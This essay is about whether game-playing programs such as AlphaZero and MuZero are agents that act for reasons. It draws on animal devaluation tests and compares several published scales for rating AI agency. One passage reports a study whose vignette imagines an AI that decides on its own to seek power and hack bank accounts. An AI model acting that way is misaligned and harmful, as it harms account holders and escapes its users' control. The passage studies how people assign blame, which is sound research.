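AlphaZero plays the queen sacrifice on e8 once its search has found that the sacrifice leads to checkmate. Whether the checkmate is its reason for the move depends partly on what a reason is, and partly on what the program would do if checkmate stopped being worth anything. Psychologists have tested how animals act when an outcome loses its value since at least 1981.

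### How psychologists tell goals from habits

A rat that presses a lever for food is under goal-directed control if it presses because it represents food as the result and wants food now. It is under habitual control if it presses only because it has learned that pressing is a good thing to do in that cage. The rat presses in both cases, so nobody can tell which kind of control it is under by watching it train.

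A devaluation experiment makes a reward less attractive without changing anything else. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test, the mice could drink as much of that flavour as they liked for 45 minutes, and before another they had a flavour they had tasted only outside training. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, as goal-directed animals should, whereas habitual animals would have kept pressing as before.

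The lever delivers no food during these tests. According to *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, this makes rats rely on what they already represent about actions and outcomes. If the food kept coming, a habitual rat could learn during the test that pressing now brings something it doesn't want. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that did much the same. The researchers put one group off sucrose pellets with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and gave a second group ordinary salt. When pressing produced no pellets, the two groups pressed about equally often. Once it produced pellets again, the group with the aversion pressed less.

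The nearest equivalent in computing is the difference between programs that plan with a model and programs that don't, such as those trained by Q-learning.

### Butlin's case for agency and reasons

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents in a minimal sense. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state tracks something in its surroundings. For example, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets acts in this sense.

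Butlin thinks this is too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to answer "panda" when a certain internal pattern appears, and it did so because the pattern tracks pandas. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to choose an answer for what that answer makes possible. A program learning an Atari game has to learn to choose moves this way, because a move that scores nothing may make a large score possible later. Butlin therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value.

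He still requires an agent to learn. On his view, a program that only plans, using a model its programmer supplied, has too little autonomy to be an agent. Räz (2016) defends a similar requirement in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, arguing that learning is how the mechanism behind a system's behaviour comes to belong to the system and not to its designers. AlphaZero plans with rules that its programmers wrote, but it meets the learning requirement because it learned its policy and values from games in which each move affected the next position. MuZero meets it more easily because it also learned its model.

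Under this requirement, Leela would be an agent and Stockfish probably wouldn't, which is odd because Stockfish is stronger and both choose moves by searching ahead. Butlin denies that a program is an agent if it merely learned to copy an agent's choices from examples, because copying takes no account of what those choices lead to. Stockfish's newest network learned from positions that Leela had scored, and its search follows rules that people supplied. Butlin accepts that agency depends on a system's history, and even holds that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent straight away. But a program's history seems the wrong basis for answering a question about how it chooses its moves.

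Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), claims that systems which search forward with a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. As Dung summarises the argument, these systems represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and use both to choose. They therefore act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. For the sacrifice on e8, the facts are that Black has to capture the queen and that White's rook then gives mate, and AlphaZero's search represents both. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability, modelling the possible outcomes of one's actions, as the essential property of agency in general.

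### Dung's reply

Dung answers that Butlin has described goal-directed control, which Dung's framework already counts under goal-directedness, and that philosophers usually think acting for reasons requires more than this. When you reach for a cup, your brain may calculate where various movements would take your hand, but you can't bring those calculations to mind or reflect on them. Dung warns that if calculating outcomes were enough, behaviour driven by such processes might count as intentional action.

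The comparison with the motor system fits AlphaZero badly in one respect. We hesitate to credit the motor system with reasons partly because it belongs to a person, who has reasons of their own. AlphaZero's search doesn't belong to any larger mind, and it chooses every move. But Dung's conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison. A lift controller that sends whichever car it calculates will arrive soonest also represents facts that favour what it does, and few people would say that it has reasons. Something has to separate the controller from a person deciding whether to take the stairs, and Dung's candidates are beliefs and the ability to reflect on reasons.

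### Do the programs have beliefs?

Dung takes his conditions for belief from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. They require that a system can combine and revise its information, take in new information, and group it with what it already has on the same subject. The information must also be separate enough from motives and have some structure, typically with parts that represent objects or properties.

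The positions in AlphaZero's search tree do well on separateness. A position records where the pieces are but not whether that is good, so the search could combine it with any score. AlphaZero's learned value estimates are less separate, because each one mixes how likely the outcomes are with how desirable they would be. A value of 0.2, for example, can mean 60 per cent wins and 40 per cent losses, or 20 per cent wins and 80 per cent draws.

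On this point, MuZero has a weaker claim than AlphaZero to be acting for reasons. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed its hidden states only to predict rewards, values and good moves, all of which depend on the single objective it was trained on. Guei and colleagues could accurately reconstruct the board from the hidden states of legal Gomoku positions, but MuZero has no second motive to combine that information with.

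AlphaZero's positions are structured as pieces on squares because its designers represented them that way. MuZero's training doesn't require any part of a hidden state to stand for a bishop. A network may still develop structure that its training doesn't require. For example, Leela's network learned to store information about a future move at that move's destination square.

Both programs take in the new position after every move, and AlphaZero's search lowers its estimate of a move when it finds a strong reply. Neither program can revise its general knowledge of the game after training. AlphaZero can't revise the rules even during training, whereas MuZero could learn different ones. AlphaZero therefore has something fairly close to beliefs about the current position, but the case that it has beliefs about chess is much weaker.

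Reflection is harder to find. The philosopher Marta Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, mentions a feature of AlphaGo that looks like a small step towards it. If the most visited move at the end of a search doesn't also have the highest value, AlphaGo keeps searching. It is checking its own conclusion, but only by comparing two numbers using a rule that people wrote. Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero can consider whether a coming checkmate is a good reason to give up a queen and decide that it isn't.

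AlphaZero and MuZero do not fully meet Dung's conditions for acting for reasons. They could still act for reasons in Butlin's less demanding sense, because Dung leaves open other ways of doing so.

### Scenarios without general knowledge

Halina compares AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight. In one experiment, a raven faced food hanging from a perch on a long string. After a few pecks at the string, it pulled up a length, stepped on the slack, reached down for more, and repeated the sequence without error until it had the food. It had never done this before. Some psychologists explain such behavior by the ability to simulate a course of action in advance and an understanding of general properties of objects, such as weight and rigidity, that carry over to unfamiliar problems.

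Halina credits AlphaGo with the first because its tree search tries out moves before the program commits to one, including moves that its policy network doesn't favour. She denies it the second because it can't successfully play variants of Go that human players can typically pick up. Her examples are Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, and the Korean game bangneki, which adds a fixed wager for every ten points of the winning margin. Halina extends the point to AlphaZero, which can train on many games but can't apply what it learned in one to another.

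The animal side of this comparison is open to doubt. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later found that her species naturally makes hooked tools, so she may not have worked out what a hook is for.

Both rules that Halina cites concern scoring. If a variant of Go changed only the scoring, a program given the rules could still work out exactly what each move does, but it would lack good estimates of how valuable the results are. The value of a result is also what changes for a rat that no longer wants its pellets.

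### Reversing the score

We can apply a devaluation test to the two programs as a thought experiment. After training AlphaZero, engineers reverse the score, so that giving checkmate earns −1 and being checkmated earns +1, but they leave the network unchanged. A human player who heard about the new rule could start trying to lose on the next move.

Something close to this is possible in practice. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) transferred trained networks, used with tree search, to new games without retraining them. One was misère Hex, in which completing the normally winning chain loses the game.

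In the queen sacrifice example, AlphaZero's search now scores the mate as −1 instead of +1 when it reaches it. White could decline to give mate after Black captures the queen, but White would then be a queen down, and the value network, which was trained on the old scoring, might rate that at −0.8. If the network rates some quiet move at 0.1, the search shifts its visits to that move and AlphaZero doesn't sacrifice. Its play has changed without retraining, but it has rejected the sacrifice partly for an outdated reason. A player who wants to lose should be pleased to be a queen down, at least against an opponent playing ordinary chess.

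Earlier in the game, hardly any simulations reach the end, so AlphaZero would play much as before. It would bring out its pieces, win material and build up an attack, then avoid each checkmate its search found. In noughts and crosses, where a search can follow every line to the end, the same kind of program would switch to the new goal completely.

MuZero's play wouldn't change, because its search uses learned values even for positions where the game has ended. It would sacrifice the queen, give mate, receive −1 and do the same in the next game. The rats with the aversion also kept pressing while no pellets came, but they changed their behavior when they got pellets again. MuZero would change only if engineers restarted its training, and even then the old results in its store of past games would slow the change.

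This comparison may be unfair to MuZero. Eating its fill changes something inside a mouse, whereas the engineers changed a score that MuZero's search never uses. Reversing the sign of the values that the search does use would be a closer match. MuZero would then look for moves that its model predicts will turn out badly, and its play would change without retraining. Its search therefore keeps what a move leads to separate from what the result is worth.

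MuZero would probably be clumsy at losing on purpose, though, because its policy network would keep suggesting good moves. He and colleagues also found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating ways of playing it wasn't trained on, which would certainly include trying to lose. AlphaZero would have only the first problem.

Both programs have the machinery for goal-directed control, but much of its input is stored value. AlphaZero is most clearly goal-directed where its search reaches finished games. Elsewhere, it works out consequences for a while and then relies on what it learned in training. MuZero relies on training throughout, so it ranks below AlphaZero in goal-directed control, even though it learned more for itself.

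Experiments on MuZero suggest the same. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) used an easier test, in which the program keeps learning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes how such a test works. A program first learns to head for one of two end points. The rewards then change to make the other end point better, but the program gets new experience only near the original one. If it plans well, it should now head for the better one from everywhere, including places it hasn't revisited. The score is how much more training it needs to do this, and zero is ideal.

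On Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car has to get up a hill, MuZero did much better than Sarsa(λ), a method without a model. It still fell well short of the ideal, which is good evidence that it doesn't adapt at once. It may have fallen short because its model depends partly on the policy it was following when it learned. MuZero's lead over Sarsa(λ) is only weak evidence that it adapts by planning, because, according to the later paper, better representations or better exploration can also reduce the retraining a program needs.

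### Changing what the moves do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on a similar idea. It proposes that an agent is a system that would choose its actions differently if they had different effects.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

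0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice sent the mouse the wrong way three quarters of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so the rock isn't an agent, however well it blocks the pipe.

By this definition, a policy that has been trained and then frozen is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat.

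AlphaZero's search makes it a partial exception. Suppose chess gains a new rule that lets a king jump over a pawn directly in front of it, and engineers add the rule to the program that AlphaZero searches with. The mate on e8 is no longer mate, because the black king can escape to g6. Once the search gets that far, it finds White with a rook against a queen, and AlphaZero stops favouring the sacrifice. Without any further training, it has adapted to a change in what its moves do. MuZero's model would still predict a win, so MuZero would give up its queen.

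AlphaZero handles the new rule better than the reversed score because its search applies the rules at every step but uses actual results only when a line of play reaches the end of the game. Its learned estimates of what happens beyond the search tree would be out of date in both cases.

Butlin would still count a frozen MuZero as an agent, because its moves result from the right kind of learning, while Kenton and colleagues would not, because it wouldn't adapt. The test used by Kenton and colleagues suits a question about reasons better. If someone says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, we expect them to leave it at home when the forecast is dry. If they would carry it anyway, the forecast wasn't their reason.

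By that standard, if AlphaZero's search has reached the checkmate, the mate is its reason, in Butlin's thin sense, for sacrificing the queen. If the engineers change the rules so that the position isn't mate, or change the score so that mate is worth nothing, AlphaZero no longer sacrifices the queen. When AlphaZero castles in the opening, it usually relies on values learned in training, and nothing its search finds about the end of the game explains the choice.

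## The agency profile compared with other systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo, two language models and a self-driving car on four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo came last on every scale except autonomy. They designed the scales to help governments and developers decide how much oversight a system needs, so a program that can only affect a game of Go was unlikely to score highly.

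### The four scales

Each scale runs from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its levels come from the car industry's six levels of driving automation. A system at level 2 can perform a range of tasks, but a person must be ready to take over at any time. At level 3 it does most tasks alone and relies on people for critical decisions. At level 4 it needs no help in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it never needs help.

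Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people.

| Impact | Simulated environment | Acting through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A system with complete control of a simulated world gets the same score as a robot that can do very little in the real one.

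Goal complexity is at level 1 if the system pursues a single goal directly and at level 2 if the goal takes a more complex sequence of actions. At level 3 the system breaks a goal into subgoals, and at level 4 it balances and orders many of them. At level 5 it can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague instructions. Generality is at level 1 if the system handles one task, such as a single game. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, such as board games, and level 3 covers several different domains. Level 4 requires most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, and level 5 requires all of them.

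### Why AlphaGo scored as it did

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy because it evaluates positions and chooses moves without oversight, but people start and end its games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament procedure. Its efficacy is 1 because it acts only in a simulated game, where it can affect the result but not the rules. Its only goal is to maximise its probability of winning, which takes a long sequence of moves, so its goal complexity is 2. Its generality is 1 because it plays only Go.

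ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to start each task and check the answer, but what it writes can influence what people do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can also operate a computer. A Waymo car drives itself through traffic while balancing safety, speed and comfort, and what happens on the road can't be undone.

AlphaGo's efficacy and autonomy scores are open to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say AlphaGo has complete mastery of its domain, and they define impact partly by how much control a system has over outcomes. By that definition, its impact in a game of Go might be comprehensive, which would raise its efficacy to 3. Its autonomy could be 4, since it makes every critical decision during a game by itself, and the Waymo car scored 4 even though people monitor it remotely and sometimes help it.

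Other researchers use "autonomy" differently. Tallam gives AlphaGo as an example of a fully autonomous system, while Dung lists game-playing reinforcement learning agents as minimally autonomous. They disagree more about what to measure than about what AlphaGo does. Tallam looks at whether a system operates independently, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at how much supervision it needs, and Dung also counts learning.

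### Scoring AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero is famous for learning without human games and MuZero for learning without the rules, but neither advance affects the first three scores. Supervision during play is the same however the program learned, and both programs still pursue a single goal inside a game. The advances may, however, raise the generality score.

The generality score depends on whether we score the algorithm or the trained network. AlphaZero's algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, which matches the description of level 2 almost exactly. But each trained network plays one game and can't transfer what it learned to another, which fits level 1. MuZero's algorithm also learned 57 Atari games and video compression. That could justify a 3, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate level 3 with a mixture of linguistic, logical and creative tasks.

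| What we score (inferred) | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained AlphaZero or MuZero network, with its search | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AlphaZero's algorithm | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MuZero's algorithm | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 |

Scoring the trained network is fairer because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the language models that way. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 based on a single network that translates, gives advice and writes code. If we scored training methods, we would have to credit ChatGPT's method with everything researchers have trained that kind of network to do. The algorithm's generality is still useful to know, but it mostly describes how easily researchers can adapt the method to a new task.

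Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect a system's profile to change with how people use it. For example, MuZero has higher efficacy in video compression, though the efficacy table has no obvious column for changes to real files. An efficacy score of 2 seems about right, because MuZero chooses only one number for each frame.

### Which system has more agency?

Under Dung's ranking rule, one system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't use this rule, but we can apply it to their scores.

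Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than AlphaGo, because the two are equal on autonomy and Claude is higher on the other three scales. The Waymo car is higher than AlphaGo on all four. AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 can't be ranked, since AlphaGo is higher on autonomy and ChatGPT is higher on the rest. Claude ranks above ChatGPT, but the Waymo car can't be ranked against either language model because its generality is lower.

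The rule therefore ranks three of the six pairs. If the scores on different scales were independent and never tied, it would rank one pair in eight on average, because one system would have to score higher on all four scales. The higher proportion suggests that these properties tend to increase together, although four hand-picked systems are weak evidence.

Some of these rankings depend on a single disputed score. If AlphaGo scored 4 for autonomy, Claude would no longer outrank it. If we scored MuZero's algorithm and gave it a 3 for generality, it would score higher than the Waymo car on that scale, so the car would no longer outrank it. Raising AlphaGo's efficacy score to 3 would not change any of the rankings.

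### Adding a scale for planning

None of the four scales measures planning by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the length of a plan as one sign of goal complexity, along with the number of objectives and constraints a system must handle. They compare a complex goal to a maze with many steps and many choices at each one, which describes Go well. But their goal complexity levels depend mainly on whether the system breaks its goal into subgoals. AlphaGo therefore scores lower on this scale than ChatGPT-3.5, even though they say ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to break down sufficiently complex requests.

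Suppose we add a fifth scale for planning and put AlphaGo at the top. The exact numbers don't matter, because the rule uses only their order. Claude and the Waymo car are now lower than AlphaGo on one scale, so neither outranks it, and AlphaGo can't be ranked against any of the other three systems. The only ranking left is Claude above ChatGPT, assuming that Claude plans at least as well as ChatGPT.

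A new dimension can break a ranking in this way, or decide between two systems that were tied on every other dimension. It can't reverse a ranking, or create one between two systems that each already scored higher than the other on some dimension. Each added dimension therefore tends to leave fewer pairs of systems we can rank, which is a reason to add one only if it measures something the others miss.

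Whether AlphaGo belongs at the top depends on what the planning scale measures. There are at least three options.

- If it measures how far and how accurately a system works out consequences in its own environment, AlphaGo should come first.
- If it measures how much time a plan covers, AlphaGo's plans last a few hours at most. This would also make the same moves count as less planning whenever the players had a faster clock.
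- If it measures the range of situations in which a system can plan, AlphaGo probably comes last and the original rankings return.

The third option mostly measures generality again, so the first makes more sense for a separate scale. With that choice, though, we can't infer from a very high planning score whether a system could plan a holiday.

Results from recent language models give some evidence that planning should be measured on its own scale. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. Action planning and simulation was among their weakest abilities, while language, social cognition and general knowledge were among the strongest. These rankings compare abilities within each system, so they don't show that the systems plan badly by human standards. But a score for language alone would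 have given a misleading idea of how well they plan.

### The profile on Dung's dimensions

Dung's framework includes a dimension for planning but none for generality. He doesn't score AlphaZero or MuZero, but he comments on chess engines, game-playing learners, AlphaGo and language models. The table marks his judgements as "stated", including those about a whole class of systems, and the rest as "inferred".

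| Dimension | AlphaZero | MuZero | ChatGPT without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal (stated for chess engines); high where its search reaches the end of a game (inferred) | At least minimal, with less goal-directed control than AlphaZero (inferred) | Minimal (stated for language models) |
| Autonomy | Minimal (stated for game-playing learners) | Minimal (stated for game-playing learners); slightly above AlphaZero (inferred) | None (stated) |
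| Efficacy | Low (inferred) | Low (stated for video-game programs) | None (stated) |
| Planning | Some (stated for reinforcement learners); very high in its game (inferred) | Some (stated for reinforcement learners); very high in board games, less deep in Atari (inferred) | Very limited (inferred) |
| Intentionality | Not established (inferred) | Not established (inferred) | Not established (inferred) |

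Dung says that knowing AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo simulation is enough to conclude that it can plan to some degree. His point also applies to AlphaZero and MuZero, because they search in much the same way. ChatGPT's entry for planning is based on his remark that a chatbot is severely limited in long-term planning if it can't carry knowledge from one conversation to another.

The last row is the least certain. Dung thinks some present or near-future reinforcement learning systems that plan with a model could meet the conditions for having beliefs. AlphaZero and MuZero still cannot reflect on their reasons.

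If all three systems are equal on intentionality, AlphaZero has more agency than ChatGPT under the ranking rule, because it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales use a different list of dimensions, and on those scales ChatGPT's generality and goal complexity prevented any ranking.

This result is fragile. Dung suggests that a system's ability to reason in words could be evidence that it can reflect on its reasons, and if ChatGPT had even slightly more ability to reflect than AlphaZero, the two could no longer be ranked.

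The difference in autonomy is also questionable. ChatGPT waits for a prompt, but AlphaZero also waited for its opponent's moves in its 2017 matches. A chatbot's environment consists of messages, so there seems to be little basis for treating a prompt as an instruction but an opponent's move as part of the environment. The case for minimal autonomy is stronger for MuZero in Atari games, where it keeps acting without waiting for another player.

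AlphaZero and MuZero can't be ranked against each other on these dimensions, because AlphaZero has more goal-directed control and MuZero relies a little more on learning. The two programs' trained networks are tied on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. Neither program can be ranked against a cat, which has much higher autonomy and efficacy but presumably can't plan as far ahead as either program does in Go. AlphaZero's planning doesn't even place it above a bacterium, because a bacterium can affect the physical world without help.

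### The case for a single scale

A regulator who wants to require a licence for the most agentic systems needs to know which systems those are, and it doesn't help much to learn that two of them can't be ranked. A single scale allows any two systems to be compared. It is also easier to explain, as the levels of driving automation show.

Tallam proposes a scale of agency as a basis for regulation and risk assessment. Systems that follow fixed rules are at level 0, and AlphaZero is at level 1 because it optimises a given reward. Level 2 is for systems that adapt their strategy to changing conditions. Level 3 is for systems that set their own goals, with AutoGPT as the example. Level 4 is for systems that interact with others, such as CICERO, Meta's program for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation.

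The levels measure different properties. Levels 1 and 3 concern where goals come from, while level 4 concerns the presence of other agents. AlphaZero always has an opponent, so it fits level 4 as well as level 1. CICERO needs abilities that AlphaZero lacks, such as persuading people, but it is hard to see why these abilities should count as a step beyond choosing one's own goals.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) use a more consistent scale. Agency is low if a person chooses both the goal and the means, medium if the person chooses only the goal, and high if the AI chooses both. They adopt Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an AI agent but acknowledge that they vary only autonomy. AlphaZero would count as medium, since people chose the goal of winning and the program chooses the moves.

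The study tested how the scale affects people's judgements with a story about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In the low version, the user tells the AI to hack the accounts. In the medium version, the user only asks it to make money. In the high version, the AI itself decides to seek power and then money. More than 50 participants per version rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user each caused the outcome.

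| AI's agency | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 |
| High | 78 | 48 |

The ratings changed a lot when the AI chose the means, but the difference between the medium and high versions was not significant. Choosing the final goal, which AlphaZero never does, may therefore matter less to people's judgements of responsibility than choosing how to reach it. The study measures what people think about an imaginary AI, so it doesn't show how much agency a system really has.

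We could also average each profile's scores to get a single scale. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the averages are 1.75 for AlphaGo, 2.5 for ChatGPT-3.5, 3.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 for the Waymo car. This ranks every pair, but some of the rankings depend on giving the scales equal weight. Claude would rank above the car if generality had more than 40 per cent of the weight and the other three scales shared the rest equally. AlphaGo would rank above ChatGPT only if autonomy had more than about 57 per cent of the weight.

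No choice of positive weights could put AlphaGo above Claude. Dung's rule identifies the rankings that hold under any such choice, so it is a good way to check how much an average depends on the weights. Averaging also treats a step from 2 to 3 as equal on every scale, which nothing in the definitions supports.

Averaging a system's profile into a single number loses little information when the systems being compared differ mainly in overall level. This was the case in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, where the profiles had broadly the same shape. An average loses much more information about AlphaZero, because its planning is far ahead of everything else in its profile.

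For regulation, the biggest drawback of a total is that it doesn't show which safeguard a system needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest closer monitoring for high autonomy, safety measures and impact assessments for high efficacy, and better ways to check a system's behaviour when its goals are complex. They think full autonomy is undesirable unless a system's effects are contained and its abilities are both limited and well aligned with what people want. AlphaZero nearly meets these conditions, so giving it more autonomy would add little risk. The same increase would be serious in a system that controls a power station, but the two systems' averages would rise by the same amount.

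*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) applies Dung's profile to healthcare and notes that people who defend the idea of degrees of agency often use the word "agenticness", which places systems on a spectrum. *Active Inference* (2026) objects to using levels of autonomy as shorthand for agency. It argues that researchers kept an early, weak definition based on autonomy and goal-directedness and neglected a stronger one that included beliefs, plans, emotions and obligations. Including plans would strengthen the case for calling AlphaZero an agent, but including emotions or obligations would not, so AlphaZero wouldn't necessarily count as more of an agent under the stronger definition.

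### Separating agency from intelligence

AlphaZero's planning could also count as intelligence rather than agency. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, draw roughly this distinction for agents built on language models. They object that tests of these agents mix intelligence with agency by mostly measuring reasoning, tool use and task completion. An agent might fail a long task because it lacks the ability or because it stops pursuing the task.

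The three dimensions are preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is whether it keeps pursuing a goal and changes its strategy when it meets an obstacle.

Boddy and Joseph propose to measure these dimensions inside the model. Researchers would train a simple classifier to read each one from the network's activations, and a second to find the direction in which those activations change as the property increases. Shifting the activations in that direction or its opposite should then raise or lower the property. An agent in critical infrastructure, for instance, might be given low independence but high persistence. They present this as a hypothesis that still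 needs testing. If it works, regulators could cap a system's agency without limiting its intelligence.

AlphaZero falls outside the framework's intended scope, but within a game it would probably score high on all three dimensions, because it consistently prefers winning, never asks for clarification and adapts its play to its opponent. A weak chess program could score just as high, and neither could cause much harm. The framework separates agency from playing strength, but it also leaves out efficacy, which explains much of why AlphaZero is safe.

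Dung agrees that agency should not be reduced to intelligence, but he includes planning in agency because it lets a system act on long-term goals instead of reacting to its immediate situation. He expects advanced planning to go with general intelligence, and AlphaZero is an exception if deep planning in a single game counts as advanced. Both approaches can describe the program accurately, but Boddy and Joseph's is more useful for asking how strongly a system will pursue its goals, and Dung's for asking how well it can work out a way to reach them.

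*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven dimensions, including cognitive, environmental, social and creative ones. For cognitive autonomy, a calculator is at level 0 because it does nothing without direct input, while a chatbot that answers only when someone messages it is at level 1. AlphaZero would score near the bottom however well it plans. It might score higher if its designers let it compute during the opponent's turn, because the scale counts background processing. This small change in a setting would make AlphaZero stronger but no less dependent on people.

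Fourie classifies agency by kind rather than by degree. His typology asks whether agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. It allows a system to be a legal agent without being a moral one. He thinks this will matter more as systems pursue instrumental goals that make it hard to trace an action to a particular person. AlphaZero's plans contain many instrumental goals, but they all concern the board, so nobody has needed to decide who is legally responsible for its moves.

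### How agents of 2026 would differ

For their comparison, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used language models that are now old, ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). They expected tools, better reasoning and memory to raise a model's scores, and AI agents have since gained all three.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes how products such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code have fundamentally changed how people develop software. People with no technical background now use them to make complex programs. The report contrasts these products with DeepMind's early Go and Atari systems, which it calls scientific marvels with "little practical significance".

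On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, this suggests higher autonomy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level of 3, since someone who can't program can't supervise each step. It also suggests goal complexity above 4 in one respect, because turning a layperson's request into a working program requires interpreting vague instructions, which is part of level 5. The other part of level 5, generating goals without limit, doesn't follow, because the user still asks for the program.

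Suppose a coding agent scores 4 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. These are rough guesses, but they show that the efficacy score matters most. The agent would outrank AlphaGo even if AlphaGo's autonomy were also 4, which would make the most doubtful ranking among the original four systems secure. It still couldn't be ranked against the Waymo car, which has higher efficacy but lower generality. If the agent's efficacy were also 4, it would outrank the car. Software that controls machines or moves money could justify a 4, but the efficacy table has no clear place for it.

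If planning had its own scale, we again couldn't rank the coding agent and AlphaZero against each other, as long as we scored only the agent's own planning. But an agent that can run programs can also run a chess engine, such as Leela or Stockfish. If the engine counts as part of the agent, the agent could match AlphaZero on planning in chess and exceed it on most of the other scales.
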